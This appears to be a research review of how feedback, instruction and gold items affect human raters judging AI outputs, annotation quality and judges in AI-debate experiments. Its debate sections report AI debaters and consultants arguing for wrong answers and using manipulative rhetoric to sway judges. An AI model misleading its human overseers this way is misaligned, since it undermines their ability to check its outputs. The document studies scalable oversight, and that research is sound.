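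People also have to learn how reliable the AI is. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer to each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice to match its accuracy. This result is consistent with Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received an AI's recommendations about whether people were over 21 but no explicit feedback, and as a group they showed no sign of learning. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both results fit the idea that people need to see outcomes to learn when to trust an AI. Outside experiments, people often don't see outcomes, because they tend to ask language models about things they don't already know.

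### Feedback or instruction?

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared telling people which pictures were fake, which leaves them to work out what gave the fakes away, with explaining what to look for. The analysis covered 1,112 of the 1,200 people in the United States who took part in the online experiment.

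The feedback group judged ten practice images, five real and five AI-generated, and learned after each one whether they were right, but got no explanation. Two other groups read descriptions of common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections, either as text alone or beside example pictures. A fourth group played a game that involved clicking on the errors, and a fifth read about how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 new images, 10 of them fake, without feedback. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and a smaller sample of 561 people after exclusions.

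| Training | Fakes identified | Real images identified | Fakes, repeat study | Real images, repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Feedback on ten images | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| Written cues | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Written cues with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| How image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

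Feedback had no detectable effect in either study. In the main study, the 95% interval for its effect on spotting fakes, calculated from the group averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3, so a large benefit is unlikely. Cues with pictures did raise the share of fakes spotted, by about 13 points in both studies. The practice fakes in the feedback condition were much the same as the example pictures in the cue condition, so the two conditions differed mainly in whether participants received an explanation.

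The feedback group may have become overconfident. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in their ability at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 68 in the untrained group. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09), but the feedback group had the highest average confidence of any group and the lowest accuracy on fakes.

Geissler and colleagues suggest that ten practice images may have been too few, but that is probably not the whole explanation. At the average rate of improvement in the Czech experiment, ten rounds would have raised someone's accuracy from 61% to about 73%. The images may also have been too easy, since the researchers chose fakes with visible errors to illustrate the cues and acknowledge that these were not fully photorealistic. Someone who gets most of the practice items right learns little from being told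 so, and may end up overestimating their ability. An employer who chooses only obvious gold items could have the same effect on raters.

The two tasks also required different kinds of learning. Many of the Czech participants had a general belief about AI writing that was backwards, and feedback could reverse it. Someone judging images who has never thought to check reflections has to learn to do so, and being told "Incorrect, this image was fake" doesn't direct their attention to the mirror.

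Adding feedback to the cues did not obviously help either. The game used the same cues and pictures as the best condition, and also told players whether they had found each error. In both studies, players improved less at spotting fakes than people in the best condition, and in the repeat study they also mistook more real images for fakes. But the game also had a timer and points, so the feedback may not have caused the worse results.

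Professionals can benefit from instruction too. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson in which an expert pointed out patterns in 57 examples, and then judged 40 more images. One group saw image set A before the lesson and set B after, and the other group saw the sets in the opposite order.

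The paper reports that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, but this gain appears to be too high. The figure comes from a regression term that, with this design, reflects how much easier one set of images was than the other. In the same regression, accuracy on set A was 72% among analysts who saw it before the lesson and 78% among those who saw it afterwards. On set B it was 68% and 73%, so the gain was 5 or 6 points. The paper's signal detection analysis, which avoids the problem by averaging over both orders, shows a rise in d′ of 0.36 and no significant shift in threshold. All the analysts attended the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from practice on the first 40 images.

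Other studies don't separate instruction from feedback. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training, in which they saw typical flaws in AI-generated faces, judged ten faces with feedback, and saw the flaws again. Among people with ordinary face-recognition ability, an untrained group did worse than chance (d′ = −0.49) because they tended to find the AI faces more convincing than the real ones. A separately recruited group that received the training performed roughly at chance (d′ = −0.07).

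The trained group also spent longer on each face, an average of 3.0 seconds instead of 1.6, which may have helped by itself. It was also less inclined to call faces real. But Gray and colleagues found an improvement in a second experiment too, where participants had to pick the fake from a pair. As in the Czech experiment, a change in threshold could not have produced that result.

Instruction and labelled examples can also shift people's thresholds without improving their skill much. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, those who had a short training session did 2.79 percentage points better than a control group. They seemed to get better at identifying synthetic faces but worse at identifying real ones.

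*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with voices. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and judged 297 more. They never learned whether their answers were right. Their d′ for human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, which was not statistically significant, but their thresholds clearly shifted. The researchers suggest that participants may have come to expect more AI voices because two-thirds of the training recordings were AI-generated. After the training, recordings of brain activity showed new differences between responses to human and AI speech, but participants' answers hardly reflected them.

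### How large are the effects?

The change in d′ is a rough common scale for comparing these experiments. The figures for Milička and colleagues and for Geissler and colleagues were converted from group averages, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Experiment | Training | Material | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milička and colleagues | Feedback after every pair | Czech text | +0.36 |
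| Geissler and colleagues, main study | Feedback on ten images | Images | −0.02 |
| Geissler and colleagues, repeat study | Feedback on ten images | Images | +0.09 |
| Geissler and colleagues, main study | Cues with pictures | Images | +0.21 |
| Geissler and colleagues, repeat study | Cues with pictures | Images | +0.39 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 30-minute lesson | Images | +0.36 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary ability | Cues and ten rounds of feedback | Single faces | +0.42 |
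| Yang and colleagues | Labelled recordings | Voices | +0.15 (not significant) |

The successful methods raised d′ by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. A gain of 0.36 would raise the accuracy of the rater in the earlier example, who had a d′ of 0.84, from about 66% to about 73%. This assumes an even mix of sound and faulty outputs and a threshold that balances the two kinds of error. The improvement would be useful to a company that collects many thousands of judgements, but the rater would still misjudge more than a quarter of the outputs.

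Feedback produced one of the larger gains in one experiment and the smallest in another, so the conditions matter more than the average. It worked when it came after every judgement and could correct a widespread false belief, but failed when it consisted of ten easy examples with no explanation. Two experiments are too few to establish that these differences caused the gap in results, and nobody has varied them one at a time on the same material.

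None of the experiments on AI-made content asked participants to find a factual error, a bug in a program, a gap in an argument or unsafe medical advice. There seem to be no controlled trials of accuracy feedback on those tasks. The results may not carry over to them, because content from one generator often shares features that people can learn to recognise, such as a smooth style, while factual errors have less in common with one another. A rater who learns that a citation was invented may start checking citations but still overlook a wrong dose.

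However, feedback could help raters more than it helped the Czech speakers, who had only the two texts and could do little except read more carefully. Raters can often run the code or look up the source, and learning how often plausible answers are wrong might persuade them to do so. To detect this, an experiment would have to record what raters check as well as their verdicts.

The experiments also used short passages, single images or single sentences, and at least a third of the items were made by AI. By contrast, a rater may have to find one fault in several pages when most outputs are sound. None of the experiments tested feedback on preferences between two answers.

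Calibration feedback is the largest gap in the research. Ma and colleagues tested it on predictions of income, but none of the experiments on AI-made content included it.

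## Does feedback improve labels in large annotation projects?

Companies that buy labels in bulk have given workers feedback on gold items since at least 2010. They usually combine it with screening, warnings and pay, so it is hard to tell what the feedback achieves by itself. Some experiments come closer to isolating its effect, and they found modest benefits or none. Most of them studied crowd work, where a company offers small paid tasks to many people online. There is firmer evidence that the mix of gold items workers see changes which mistakes they make.

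*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) described how CrowdFlower ran such a system. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, judged whether products matched a shopper's search. They first had to pass a training stage of 20 gold items, and received no pay if they failed. After that, they saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones. When a worker got a gold item wrong, the system showed the correct answer and the reason for it. It also kept a running accuracy score for each worker, warned those whose score was too low, and blocked them if they did not improve.

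Of the 149 people who went through the training stage, 33 failed it. A system like this can improve labels even if nobody learns anything, because the weakest workers leave. An employer who compares labels from before and after introducing gold items may therefore wrongly conclude that the workers learned.

### Experiments in crowd work

In 2012, workers on Mechanical Turk typically found out only whether the employer had accepted their work, often days later. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues tested faster feedback on workers who wrote six reviews of products they owned. One group got no feedback. Another assessed each of its own reviews against a checklist of good features, such as comparing the product with others. For a third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and added comments while the worker wrote the next review.

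The expert, who did not know which group a review came from, rated the reviews from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with the expert's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The paper reports the overall difference as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic gives p = 0.053, just above that threshold. Crowd workers' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

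Many participants also dropped out or were missing from the analysis for other reasons. The researchers analysed 49 of the 67 people who started in the no-feedback group, but only 36 of 73 in the expert group and 20 of 67 in the self-assessment group. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that poor performers may have left when they realised someone would assess their work. The experiment also tested writing, which is a different skill from judging.

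The checklist worked about as well when workers applied it themselves. They may have benefited more from knowing what a good review contains than from hearing an expert's verdict. Even with the checklist, however, workers overrated their own reviews, giving them an average of 7.9, while the expert gave the same reviews 6.1.

A larger experiment produced similarly modest gains. Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, studied 1,200 workers on four types of small task. Some workers were trained whenever they got a gold item wrong, some were trained before they started, and others had no training. Trained workers performed up to 5% better and finished up to 41% faster, though these are the best results rather than averages. The training also drove out malicious workers, so selection may again explain part of the gain.

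The most direct test of feedback on gold items is in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). Workers answered difficult questions that required several web searches. The researchers assigned them to one of five conditions, then gave everyone the same five test questions.

| Training before the test | Correct answers | Workers who finished at least one test question |
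|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% |
| Two practice questions | 54% | 25% |
| Two practice questions with feedback | 51% | 26% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 52% |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% |

The second and third conditions differ only in the feedback, which was the correct answer and an expert's full solution. There is no sign that it helped. People who read the same expert solutions without attempting the questions first did best, and far fewer of them gave up.

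In Geissler and colleagues' experiment with AI-generated images, feedback may have failed because it came without an explanation. But workers in Doroudi and colleagues' experiment received a detailed explanation and still didn't benefit. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that these workers looked only for what they had got wrong. Many wrong answers came from stopping one step too early, and workers who had received feedback made that mistake less often than anyone else. But on the one question where stopping early wasn't a common mistake, 26% of them answered correctly, compared with 43% of untrained workers.

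The conditions also gave workers different incentives to read the solutions. Workers who only read them received 10 cents for each and had to wait 30 seconds before moving on, while workers who got them as feedback received no extra pay for reading and could skip them. An employer who attaches explanations to gold items may need to pay workers for the time they spend reading them.

### Feedback at AI companies

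OpenAI's early papers on learning from human preferences describe giving feedback to the labellers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, left quality control to the labelling company Scale AI. Scale tested its workers with items on which several trusted labellers agreed, and sometimes compared their labels with the researchers' own. The researchers concluded that the data was useful but not as good as their own labels.

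OpenAI's researchers worked much more closely with the labellers on their next project, which trained a model to write summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a paid training stage in which labellers compared pairs of summaries. After some of these comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

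Feedback continued during the main work. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they had disagreed with others. Labellers could also ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video. The researchers dismissed the lowest performers.

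The researchers also asked labellers to rate their confidence in each comparison on a nine-point scale. They used these ratings to work out how confident each labeller had to be before the two sides could be expected to agree 80% of the time. This is nearly the information needed for calibration feedback, but the researchers describe using the thresholds to select data, not to show labellers how well their confidence matched their results.

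On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. So when a labeller learned that a researcher preferred the other summary, a second researcher might well have agreed with the labeller. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that discussion can produce a common standard, though not necessarily a correct one.

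OpenAI continued with similar methods. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a second labeller often commented in detail on the first one's work, and the first one could reply. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

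These papers study paid raters of AI outputs, the setting that matters most here, but none of them tested its procedures by comparing labellers who received feedback with similar labellers who didn't. High agreement could have come from hiring, instructions or dismissals instead. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, so better average agreement may not always produce a better model.

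More recently, Liu and colleagues, the Imperial College and Meta team that studied bonuses for accurate annotators, wrote that annotation for language models relies on an "honor code" or on laborious checks by experts. In their experiment with 90 annotators, gold items that looked like ordinary preference questions separated careful annotators from careless ones better than obvious attention checks did. But their proposed system doesn't have annotators review their mistakes.

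### A year of direct and indirect feedback at IBM

Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues at IBM (2025) give a more detailed account in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*. They followed two groups of annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. The annotators created conversations for testing AI systems that search a set of documents and base their answers on the passages they find. For each turn, an annotator wrote a question, checked whether the retrieved passages were relevant, searched for better ones, and corrected the AI's answer. Judging AI output was therefore a large part of the job, although the annotators also had to write good questions.

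Seven of the annotators worked for IBM and could message the researchers, meet them by video and get personal replies. The other 40 worked through an outside company. The researchers met that company's representative every week and passed on feedback in batches, and the representative decided how to share it with the annotators.

In a pilot, both groups produced conversations that were too easy for the AI. The researchers told them so, sent better instructions and examples, and added automatic hints to the annotation tool. The table shows the average results before and after those changes, with per-turn figures calculated by dividing the published averages. Rosenthal and colleagues treat more edited answers and more distinct passages as signs of a harder, and therefore better, test conversation.

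| | External, pilot | External, main task | Internal, pilot | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Edited answers per conversation | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Edited answers per turn | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Distinct relevant passages per turn | 1.13 | 1.74 | 1.08 | 2.25 |

The internal group's conversations ended up much longer and more demanding. Reviewers accepted 87% of its work and 69% of the external group's. But both groups improved after the pilot, and the gap between them is smaller per turn than per conversation. Edited answers per turn rose by 0.44 in the external group and 0.52 in the internal one. The internal group had a clearer advantage in finding new passages. The external group's figures also somewhat overstate the quality of its work, because the outside company had already rejected 309 of its annotators'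 800 conversations.

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer feedback raised quality but reduced quantity and diversity. The external group produced about 5,000 conversations over the whole project and the internal group about 1,500, but the external group had 40 people and the internal group had seven. That works out to about 125 conversations per external annotator and 214 per internal one. The paper does not report how many hours each group worked, though internal annotators reported spending longer on each conversation, 60 to 75 minutes on average compared with 30 to 45. Having more people to think of questions could also explain the external group's greater diversity.

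The quality difference has other possible causes. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour, while the external ones were paid per accepted conversation, which rewarded speed. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, but 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The internal annotators also did the reviewing, and may have preferred conversations like their own. Automatic checks had flagged 74% of the external conversations the reviewers rejected, but also 60% of those they accepted. The study makes a plausible case for letting annotators talk to the people who set the task, but it can't show how much of the difference came from feedback.

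### The mix of gold items

Le and colleagues varied the share of gold items whose correct answer was "not matching", from 8% to 84% across five groups. Among the products that workers had to judge, that share was 83%. The study did not compare feedback with no feedback either.

Individual workers were most accurate, at 79%, when the gold items had nearly the same mix as the real work. When only 8% of the gold items were "not matching", workers were 69% accurate. But when the researchers combined five workers' answers by majority vote, the group whose gold items were 47% "not matching" did best, at 87.7%, compared with 85.0% for the group with the realistic mix. Answering "not matching" every time would have scored 82.7%.

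The difference between the two majority votes is small, and the researchers didn't report whether it was statistically significant. They attribute it to workers noticing when one answer is usually right and starting to favour it. This makes each worker more accurate on average, but they all miss the same exceptions, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most workers make.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It affects people who search for tumours in X-rays or weapons in luggage. The effect can be rational. Suppose a share π of items is faulty, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. A rater then makes the fewest errors by flagging an item only if the evidence is at least (1 − π)/π times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. This threshold is 1 when half the items are faulty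 and 4 when a fifth are, so the rater should require much stronger evidence when faults are rarer. This becomes a problem when misses do more harm than false alarms, as they often do in safety work.

### When majority voting makes labels worse

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied the prevalence effect in medical image labelling, a task related to judging AI outputs. Participants had to recognise blast cells, immature blood cells which the researchers treat as cancerous. The researchers first re-analysed experiments with 96 students, who knew what share of the images showed blasts and got no feedback after practice. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

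The researchers then simulated majority votes among up to seven students. In most conditions, larger groups made fewer errors. At 10% prevalence, however, the miss rate rose as the group grew. The reason is easiest to see with three raters. Suppose each has the same probability p of recognising a blast, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

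P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The gain from using three raters instead of one is this probability minus p, which simplifies to:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The first two factors are positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the product has the same sign as 2p − 1. The majority does better than one rater if p is above 0.5 and worse if p is below 0.5. Raters who each recognise 60% of blasts would recognise 65% as a group of three and 71% as a group of seven. If each recognised only 40%, the group of three would recognise 35% and the group of seven 29%.

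Likewise, if most raters overlook a certain fault in AI answers, a company that had more of them check each answer would be more likely to let the fault through. Real raters' errors are not independent, so both the benefit and the harm of adding raters are smaller than in this calculation.

### Changing the feedback stream

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. It included 290 users who each made at least 200 judgements in a contest. A third of the images were gold items, and users saw the correct answer after judging each one. Only gold items counted towards the prizes, which ranged from $30 for first place to $1 for twelfth. Users got no feedback on the other images, which were the real work.

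Blasts always made up 20% of the real work, but the researchers varied their share of the gold items, using 20% for some users and 50% for others. In half of the conditions, users answered yes or no to whether an image showed a blast, and in the other half they estimated how likely it was. Each of the four combinations had between 67 and 75 users, and nobody took part in more than one.

With the balanced gold items, users missed fewer blasts in the real work but raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had lowered their decision threshold. When 20% of the gold items were blasts, someone who always answered "no" would have been right on 80% of the items that counted. With the balanced set, that strategy would have scored 50%, so users had to look for blasts to win. They seem to have carried that habit over to the real work, where blasts were still rare.

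Every group in this experiment received feedback, so it shows that the composition of feedback matters but can't show whether feedback is better than none. The experiment also used only one task, with two possible answers, and the users chose to enter the contests.

### Asking for probabilities and correcting them

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made little difference to individual miss rates. In the groups whose gold items were 20% blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of blasts with either type of question. But when the researchers combined nine judgements of each image, averaging probabilities gave a much lower miss rate than the 28% they got from combining yes-or-no answers.

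Averaging probabilities takes into account how confident each person is, which a majority vote ignores. Suppose four people are 90% sure that a cell is a blast and five put the chance at 40%. The vote is five to four against, but the average probability is 62%, so the cell is labeled a blast.

The researchers also tried recalibration, a statistical correction made after the judgements are in. It uses the same kind of equation as Li and Steyvers's model of trust, a straight line in log-odds:

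log(f / (1 − f)) = α × log(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The researchers chose the α and β that made the corrected probabilities best fit the known answers to the gold items, first for each user separately and then for the averages of nine corrected judgements.

Correcting individuals seemed to backfire. In the groups with 20% blasts among the gold items, the individual miss rate rose to 58%, while false alarms fell from about 10–15% to 3%. Epping and colleagues attribute this to the small number of gold items per person. Someone who made the minimum 200 judgements would have seen about 67 gold items, only about 13 of them blasts, which makes the estimates of α and β unstable.

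The 50% cut-off is probably another reason the corrected labels missed most of the real blasts. Recalibration gave people suitable probabilities, but someone of moderate skill who knows that four cells in five are harmless should rarely be more than 50% sure of seeing a blast. The correction still made individual labels slightly more accurate overall, because it made people more reluctant to call anything a blast. At 20% prevalence, the original error rates correspond to an accuracy of 80% to 85%, compared with about 86% (0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 97%) after correction.

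Averaging the corrected probabilities still left a miss rate of around 55%. The averages were too cautious because they ignored that several people had independently seen something suspicious. Suppose two people each conclude that a cell has a 40% chance of being a blast. The odds before anyone looked were 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 40% corresponds to odds of 0.67, so each person's evidence multiplied the odds by about 2.67. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67, or 1.78, which is a probability of 64%, compared with 40% from averaging.

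In practice, people looking at the same picture notice many of the same things, so their evidence overlaps. The gold items show how large the correction should be. In one data set, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. For example, with α = 3 and β = 2.8, an average of 36% would become 75%, and an average of 10% would become 2%.

This second correction reduced the miss rate to about 9%, while false alarms stayed at about 3%. Of the methods the researchers tried with those gold items, it had the lowest miss rate and the lowest expected calibration error. The users never saw the correction and did not have to learn anything. An employer who already has gold items and collects probabilities could therefore improve the combined labels without improving the raters, although this requires several judgements of every item.

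The AI models that the researchers trained on the labels also improved. With the 20% gold items, the model trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts in new images, and the model trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. All the models were worse calibrated than their training labels, so a developer who needs reliable probabilities would have to check the model's calibration as well as the labels'.

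Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold items. One, with a realistic share of faulty items, would measure how accurate raters are in their normal work. The other would be used for feedback, and could contain more faulty items if the employer is more worried about misses. Gold items are expensive to make, but an employer with only one set has to choose between measuring raters accurately and teaching them to look for rare faults.

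## Do debate judges and red-teamers improve when told how they did?

Judges in debate experiments can learn which answer was right, which most annotators never find out. Researchers pick questions with known answers so that they can measure accuracy, and they can reveal each answer as soon as the judge has decided. But the main experiments with human judges compared debate with consultancy, or one style of argument with another. They didn't compare judges who got feedback with judges who didn't, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether feedback works.

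### Feedback after every debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave their judges unusually full feedback. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. The judge gave each answer a probability at the start and after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

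After giving a verdict, each judge saw the correct answer and filled in a form on why they had been right or wrong and how sound their reasoning had been. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score. The group met regularly to review debates that had gone badly, and came up with practical advice, such as asking a consultant for the text around a quotation or confronting the consultant with the best case for the other answer. The judges therefore received several kinds of feedback at once.

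The score was a version of the logarithmic score, with a charge for length:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A judge who stops after the first round with 90% confidence gets log₂(0.9), or −0.15, if right and log₂(0.1), or −3.32, if wrong. Two extra rounds would lower those scores to −0.25 and −3.42. A judge who stops after the first round with 50% confidence gets −1 either way.

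Judges in the debates between humans were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. The table shows what a judge with that accuracy would score, leaving out the penalty for length.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score if right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 75% | −0.42 | −2.00 | −0.61 |
| 88% | −0.18 | −3.06 | −0.53 |
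| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.58 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.81 |

Saying 95% instead of 88% lowers this judge's score by about 0.05 per debate, the same as one extra round. Saying 99% lowers it by about 0.28, the same as nearly six rounds. A judge would struggle to notice the milder overconfidence from a leaderboard, because even over 100 debates, chance would typically move the average score of someone who always said 95% by about 0.14 in either direction, which is more than the 0.05 lost to overconfidence.

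When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. AI systems have become much better at arguing since then, so the results with humans are probably the better guide to what judges face now.

Despite the feedback, judges remained overconfident in every setting when they claimed to be 90% to 100% sure. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates but overconfident in human consultancies. So just telling judges to be less confident would have made some of their debate judgements worse. Useful calibration feedback would have to report debates and consultancies separately, with results for each confidence band.

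The average scores show how much judges had to gain. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates. Someone with the same 84% accuracy who had written "84%" every time would have averaged about −0.63, or −0.72 after the deduction for a debate of average length. Varying their confidence from one debate to the next should have given the judges a better score than that, but their most confident mistakes more than cancelled the benefit. They couldn't have known the 84% figure in advance, but a track record would have given each judge a reasonable estimate of their own accuracy.

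### Why these results can't isolate the feedback

Every judge received the feedback, so there is no comparison group that went without it. Michael and colleagues also don't report whether judges became more accurate with experience. Even if they did, the cause could have been practice alone or changes in the debaters, who were also learning and whose lineup changed over the seven months.

The timing offers a small clue. The researchers began the human debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, so judges had received more feedback by the time they judged consultancies. They still did worse than in debates. Whatever they had learned from debates did not stop skilled consultants from misleading them in 40% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

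Judges also kept making mistakes that feedback might have been expected to correct. The researchers labelled the causes of error in the roughly 24 human debates where the judge chose wrongly, often finding more than one per debate. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after a single round, and in another 8%, immediately after changing sides, which left the debaters no chance to respond.

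In one debate, stopping early would have lowered the judge's score. The question was why a Russian spy in the story had sold weapons to some Cubans. The judge initially gave the correct answer, that the spy wanted scapegoats, a 50% probability, then lowered it to 30% after the first round. Stopping there, the judge would have scored −1.74. Over two more rounds, the debater defending that answer quoted enough of the story to raise the judge's probability to 99%, for a score of about −0.11.

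The scoring rule should have encouraged judges to continue. At 90% confidence, another round is worth the 0.05 penalty if the judge expects to end up about 92% sure. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges still stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the score didn't count. The judges were paid by the hour whatever they scored. The researchers propose making judges wait at least one more round before stopping, both after the first round and after changing their minds. This rule wouldn't depend on judges learning anything. Feedback seems more promising for overlooked arguments, where no simple rule would help.

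Michael and colleagues gave judges feedback to help them adjust their strategies quickly. They wanted to know how well debate works when everyone plays as well as possible, and they had time to collect only a limited number of debates. They warn that such feedback won't necessarily be available once an AI debate system is in use. The reported 84% accuracy therefore comes from judges who had regularly learned the right answers, and judges without that help might do worse. The researchers recommend giving human judges calibration training and continuous feedback in future projects that train AI systems to debate, but their experiment didn't test that advice.

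### A week of answers, then none

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges feedback only in the first week. They hired 30 people through an annotation company at $35 an hour, which makes this experiment closer than most to professional rating. In the first week, each person judged 24 debates and consultancies and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 more without seeing the answers. The researchers then kept the 21 people who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well.

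The training questions came from an easier set, mostly about magazine articles, and the later ones were hard questions about science fiction stories. The researchers hid the answers to the hard questions to test whether judges could learn on easy cases with known answers and then handle hard cases without them. A company that has gold items only for its easier work is in roughly the same position.

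The training also included a running score based on the squared error of each probability, much like the Brier score. Many judges came to believe that they should always claim maximum confidence, and the researchers removed the score. Such a score rewards honest probabilities on average, but people can learn the opposite if nobody explains this, because maximum confidence gives the best score on any single question they get right. The average penalty for exaggerating is also small. Someone who is right 88% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.106 when saying 88% and 0.111 when saying 95%, the highest confidence the researchers allowed.

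Instead of the score, the judges received instructions to give well-calibrated answers and spent one to two paid hours playing a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then completed several weeks of trial batches and a final test of 47 questions each, all without feedback.

In the final test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In debates they were underconfident, unlike the most confident judges in New York. Their confidence also helped identify which verdicts to trust. In debates that judges read as finished transcripts, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate.

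Khan and colleagues' experiment suggests that judges can be accurate without continuing feedback, at least after some training and on questions that careful readers had all answered correctly. It doesn't show that a short course works better than continuous feedback, because the choice of questions, the use of AI debaters and the selection of judges could also explain the results. Nor does it show that the calibration game cured overconfidence. The 95% limit ruled out the near-certain claims that did most damage in the other experiment, and all 21 judges played the game, so we can't tell what they would have done without it.

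Judges also showed no obvious improvement when they practiced without being told the answers. Across the trial batches and the final test, accuracy in these finished debates stayed between 86% and 92% when the debaters were versions of GPT-4. But the researchers kept changing the questions, the prompts and the length of the arguments, which could have hidden a small gain or loss from practice.

Other judges have needed more help with confidence. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Reading and questioning two AI debaters raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single AI consultant it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

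The judges' average Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, and saying "70%" every time after a debate would have scored about 0.21. As in New York, the judges' stated confidence was less useful than one constant figure taken from their own track record. They were most overconfident when they stated a confidence above 80%. These results suggest that calibration feedback could have corrected a lot, though Rahman and colleagues did not set out to test feedback.

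### Does practice protect judges from rhetoric?

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether manipulative rhetoric could change verdicts in debates about detective stories. Two AI debaters worked from the same facts, and each accused a different suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use one of four devices: repeatedly returning to its opening point, reasoning fallaciously, describing ordinary facts in technical jargon, or making a longer argument with an additional reason. They assigned each device equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent person.

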